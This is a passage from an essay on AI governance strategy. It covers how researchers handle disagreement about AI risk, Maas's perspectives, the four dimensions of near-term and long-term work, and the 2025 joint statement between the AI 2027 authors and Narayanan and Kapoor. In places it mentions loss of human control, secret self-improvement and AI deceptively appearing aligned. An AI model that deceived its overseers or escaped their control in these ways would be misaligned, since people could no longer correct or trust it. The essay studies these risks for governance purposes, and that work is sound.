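In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that evidence will settle experts' disagreements about AI risk. If they are right, no single map will suit everyone, and some of the maps now in use are probably wrong in important ways. Several researchers have proposed ways for a field to keep working despite this.

### Clarity, consensus and coherence

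Maas (2022), in *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, began a series of posts about the lack of agreement among people who work on the long-term governance of AI. He distinguished three things such a field might want:

- **Strategic clarity** is a grounded account of how present actions lead to good outcomes, with enough detail to produce a roadmap.
- **Strategic consensus** means that almost everyone shares the same roadmap.
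- **Strategic coherence** means that different groups' actions don't catastrophically interfere with each other.

Maas thought the field needs at least one account that provides clarity, since otherwise nobody can tell which actions would help. He was much less sure that it needs consensus. Consensus would prevent quarrels over what to do, but several clear but different roadmaps might serve the field as well or better, as long as the groups following them stay coherent. If one roadmap turned out to be wrong, the people following the others could carry on.

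Coherence can be difficult, however, because some policies help under one view of AI and do harm under another. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of limiting how many organisations can build powerful AI. This might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate the market, which they consider a serious danger if AI is a normal technology. Encouraging companies to release open models would make the market less concentrated, but might make a superintelligence harder to contain. Coherence is much easier to achieve among research projects than among campaigns, because researchers can study both policies at once, but a government can't both ban open models and promote them.

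### Maas's fifteen perspectives

Maas listed 15 perspectives, including those of people who think the whole effort is a mistake. These are some of them, in simplified form:

| Perspective | Advice |
|---|---|
| Exploratory | Do more research first, because nobody knows enough to act safely |
| Pivotal engineering | Make the first artificial general intelligence safe, then take a decisive step against unsafe systems |
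| Partisan | Help one trusted developer to get there first |
| Coalitional | Build advanced AI jointly, to avoid a race and share the benefits |
| Anticipatory | Pass laws now with future advanced AI in mind |
| Path-setting | Govern today's AI in ways that set good precedents |
| Containing | Delay advanced AI or never build it |
| Skeptical | Wait and see |
| Perspective X | Something Maas hasn't thought of |

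He arranged the perspectives by how optimistic they are about the technical problem and about governance. His tentative preferences show how such beliefs can determine a strategy. By default he favoured a mixture of six perspectives, mostly ones that provide information or keep options open. He would switch to the anticipatory and pivotal engineering perspectives if advanced AI were extremely close and the chances of making it safe were reasonable, and to containing it if the chances of making it safe were extremely low.

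One reader warned that the arrangement could suggest that each combination of beliefs leads to exactly one strategy, when several might fit. Another identified with ten of the perspectives and thought the field should pursue more or less all of them. Maas agreed that a mixture was probably best under current uncertainty, but pointed out that some perspectives conflict. For example, people with an anticipatory view want to talk openly to officials about artificial general intelligence, while some who favour path-setting would rather avoid the subject.

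Maas planned to describe each perspective's assumptions, internal disagreements and historical analogies, but the series stopped after the second post. When a reader pointed this out, Maas replied that he would probably complete it as a long report. For now, *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* is more useful for naming views that people hold vaguely than for deciding between them.

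### Four dimensions instead of two camps

Researchers often divide work on AI and society into "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that these labels mix up four separate questions:

- **Capabilities:** is the work about current AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- **Impacts:** is it about immediate effects on society or effects far in the future?
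- **Certainty:** how well do people understand the problem?
- **Extremity:** how large could the effects be?

Each is a matter of degree. Prunkl and Whittlestone described how the simpler labels had led to a misunderstanding in 2016, when the computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied to Nick Bostrom by using a survey to argue that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI being close. The two really disagreed about whether working on its risks today was important and feasible.

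Two projects show how the dimensions work. One is the colonoscopy study mentioned earlier, in which doctors lost skill after using an AI assistant. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) is the other, a report from a CSET workshop on using AI to do AI research.

| | Colonoscopy study | Toner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities** | Current | From today's coding assistants to AI that does all AI research |
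| **Impacts** | Immediate | From current company practice to a possible permanent loss of human control |
| **Certainty** | Fairly high, since researchers measured the effect | High for current uses, low for the extreme scenarios |
| **Extremity** | Worse care for some patients | Possibly human extinction |

Part of the second project describes what AI companies already do, although many people would call the project "long-term". The table also shows that neither project covers what happens to a medical profession after 30 years of relying on AI assistants. That would be a distant effect of current technology, a combination that Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected.

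The four dimensions describe a project better than they explain why someone chose it. Prunkl and Whittlestone acknowledged that a person who believes society should help the worst off first may study AI and social justice regardless of their views on certainty or extremity.

### Backing a policy for different reasons

People who disagree about the future of AI can still support the same law. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) recommended a tool from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people set aside a theoretical dispute and agree on a practical step. It suits disputes that nobody is likely to resolve soon, on matters that still require action. Stix and Maas cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an achievement that such agreements made possible.

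They suggested four areas where this might work for AI: norms for publishing risky research, rules on military AI, protection of public debate from disinformation, and limits on technology that lets authorities manipulate citizens. In the last case, someone worried about companies exploiting personal data today could vote for the same restrictions as someone who fears that a future government could use the same tools to fix its values in place forever.

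Their historical evidence is suggestive but thin. Biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 set shared standards for research on recombinant DNA, and a united group of scientists helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. By contrast, nanotechnology researchers quarrelled publicly in the early 2000s and arguably missed a chance to influence policy. Three cases can't show that unity caused these outcomes, and the missile defence scientists may have been united partly because they agreed about more than policy.

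### The joint statement of November 2025

Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen from the *AI 2027* camp have since tried something similar with Narayanan and Kapoor from the *AI as Normal Technology* camp. Their joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, appeared in Asterisk. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher at Anthropic, brought them together and wrote the first draft, which the others revised until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

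They used "strong AGI" to mean AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans. The statement has eleven points:

| What they agreed on | What they still saw differently |
|---|---|
| AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI | The *AI 2027* authors thought this might stop being true somewhat earlier |
| Strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal | Whether it is likely to arrive that soon |
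| AI will probably match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years | How much those scores reveal about real jobs |
| AI may still fail at simple tasks in 2029, such as booking a flight, and strong AGI will probably not arrive before then | When it will arrive; the *AI 2027* authors' median dates were 2030, 2033 and 2035 |
| AI will be at least as important as the internet | Whether something far more important will quickly follow |
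| Nobody has solved alignment, so people shouldn't rely on it alone | Whether other controls would work on superhuman AI |
| Current AI shouldn't have autonomous control of critical systems | The *AI 2027* authors might accept this later for AI with rigorous proof of safety |
| Developers should be open about safety, with independent audits and protection for whistleblowers | No difference stated |
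| Governments need the expertise to follow the industry | No difference stated |
| The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | No difference stated |
| A secret burst of rapid self-improvement would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one | Whether self-improvement would produce such a burst or run into outside limits |

Each side kept its own account of how AI will develop, so this is not the kind of middle position that Narayanan and Kapoor consider incoherent. For example, the two sides have different reasons to support transparency. *AI 2027* gives reason to want early warning of an intelligence explosion, while Narayanan and Kapoor want the public to know more about how people use AI and how it fails.

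But the statement takes no position on restricting open models or on chip exports, the policies on which the two views conflict most. It also doesn't specify which developers should have to undergo audits or who would enforce the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter that even the "easy" policies would be a huge challenge in practice.

The idea for the statement came from the July 2025 workshop that Toner and colleagues describe. Some participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find few. But on the longer term, people with strong views fell into two groups, one expecting rapid automation of AI research and the other expecting progress to level off much earlier. Toner and colleagues warned that new data might not settle this, because each group would interpret it using different assumptions. Participants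 still broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and that governments should prepare for it.

The joint statement promised further work on measures that could distinguish the two futures in advance. It would help if both sides wrote down what each result would mean before anyone collected the data. Some newer tests may also narrow the dispute about benchmarks. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* describes long, messy tasks, such as running a small shop, that are closer to real work.

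### Breadth makes choosing harder

In his 2020 essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe argues for a broad portfolio of research. Nobody knows which of his three perspectives on advanced AI will matter most, so he wanted the field to resemble a metropolis with close links to computer science, social science and policymaking, rather than an isolated island.

Dafoe admitted that giving many subjects a little weight makes setting priorities harder as well as more important. Someone who does this has to compare subjects as different as labour markets and nuclear submarines, whereas someone who rules most subjects out has a short list to choose from. Dafoe didn't want the field to "blindly fund" everything in social science and computer science.

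Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a portfolio. Spreading researchers across subjects helps when the first few people on a subject achieve more than later ones do, as in the earlier example of ten researchers and two questions.

Another approach is to look for policies that work in many possible futures. CFG, a European think tank, identified twenty options for Europe that it judged to perform well in all five of its scenarios, which include an arms race, international cooperation and a market dominated by a few AI companies. This reduces the risk of planning for a single future that doesn't happen, but it can lead researchers to reject a policy that would be vital in one scenario and useless in the others.

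### Too few people and too little time

A small field that follows many strategies may not finish anything. Twelve of Maas's perspectives call for specific work on advanced AI. If the 60 people Clarke counted in 2022 had split equally among these, each would have had five people. McAleese's broader count of 500 in 2025 would allow about 42 each. Nobody has proposed an equal split, and technical researchers would do some of the work, but the objection to following many strategies was much stronger in 2022. It still applies to any project that needs a large team.

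Short timelines are a better reason to concentrate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a new generation of experts does 30 units of good if advanced AI is at least eight years away, and none if it comes sooner. An emergency project at a leading AI company does 10 units in either case. If *p* is the probability that advanced AI comes in less than eight years, training is worth 30(1 − *p*) on average, so the emergency project is better only when *p* is above two thirds. A funder has to be fairly confident that timelines are short before giving up on slower work. Even the *AI 2027* authors who signed the joint statement had median dates up to five years apart.

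Short timelines also don't determine what to concentrate on. Under Maas's rule, two people who both expect advanced AI in two years could draw opposite conclusions. One who thinks it can be made safe might join a leading company to help, while one who thinks it can't might campaign to shut the company down. If the whole field concentrated on the wrong approach, it would have little time to recover.

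### When an agreement breaks down

Stix and Maas acknowledged that the incompletely theorized agreement they proposed can be brittle, because the parties may not know when it will stop working. Suppose a transparency law reveals that a company's AI now does almost all of its research. People who expect an intelligence explosion may want an immediate halt, while those who expect outside limits may be content with more monitoring. They would discover how much they disagree just when a government needed advice quickly.

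People may also agree too early, when more discussion might have led both sides to prefer a different policy. Stix and Maas acknowledged that their proposal assumes AI policy is urgent and the underlying disputes are hard to resolve, which others might deny. Early agreement was probably less of a problem for the joint statement, since Narayanan and Kapoor had already taken part in eight to ten moderated conversations between people with different worldviews over the previous year.

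A vague agreement could be the worst outcome, because if everyone endorses "responsible AI development", they lose a reason to discuss their differences without gaining a policy. Stix and Maas therefore wanted agreements to be about specific measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, start from two very broad goals: a world in which humans living alongside AI keep meaningful control over their lives, and enough stability between rival powers to build that world. Most camps could accept both goals, but they would still need to agree on the details.

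The parties can make an agreement less likely to break down by recording where they expect to stop agreeing. The joint statement partly does this, for example by noting that the *AI 2027* authors might eventually trust AI with important decisions.

### What mapmakers can do

Researchers who make a map can also limit the harm it does if the map is wrong. The simplest step is to state its frame and intended readers. Dafoe did this in his 2018 preface, and Prunkl and Whittlestone praised the preface for it, though they thought he could have explained more about why he focused on extreme risks. Maas went further by telling readers that his background in governance and international law probably biased him towards regulation.

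Authors can also name what they left out, as Reuel and colleagues did with effects on jobs. Maas uses "Perspective X" to remind readers that the list may be missing things its author never considered.

It is easy to put a date on a map, and many authors do. Fewer warn readers when a document has gone out of date, though Flynn's 2017 post now has such a label. A reader of Maas's catalogue suggested listing the evidence that should change someone's mind about each perspective, and Maas promised to add this. With that list, readers would know which parts of a map to check first.

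Inviting a rival map takes more effort, and two organisations have offered money for something close to it. On its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project offers $2,500 for a high-quality alternative to its scenario *AI 2027*, at least $250 for changing its mind on an important forecast and $100 for finding an error. At least one reader has used the scenario as the starting point for a more optimistic timeline, and the project welcomed it.

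Open Philanthropy ran a larger competition in 2023 for essays that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Schukraft reports in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the funder received 135 entries and awarded six prizes worth $225,000 in total. One winner argued that, by default, AI systems had a less than 1 percent chance of deceptively appearing aligned. Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for a forecasting tournament that the funder considered the best recent challenge to its views. Paying critics is a good sign, but the announcement doesn't mention any change to the funder's grants.

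Neither offer asked for a rival list of research questions. The competition invited new answers to two questions that Open Philanthropy had chosen, so an entrant who thought these were the wrong questions had little chance of winning. A mapmaker could instead give the same background material to someone with a different frame, ask that person to write their own headings and questions, and publish the two maps together.
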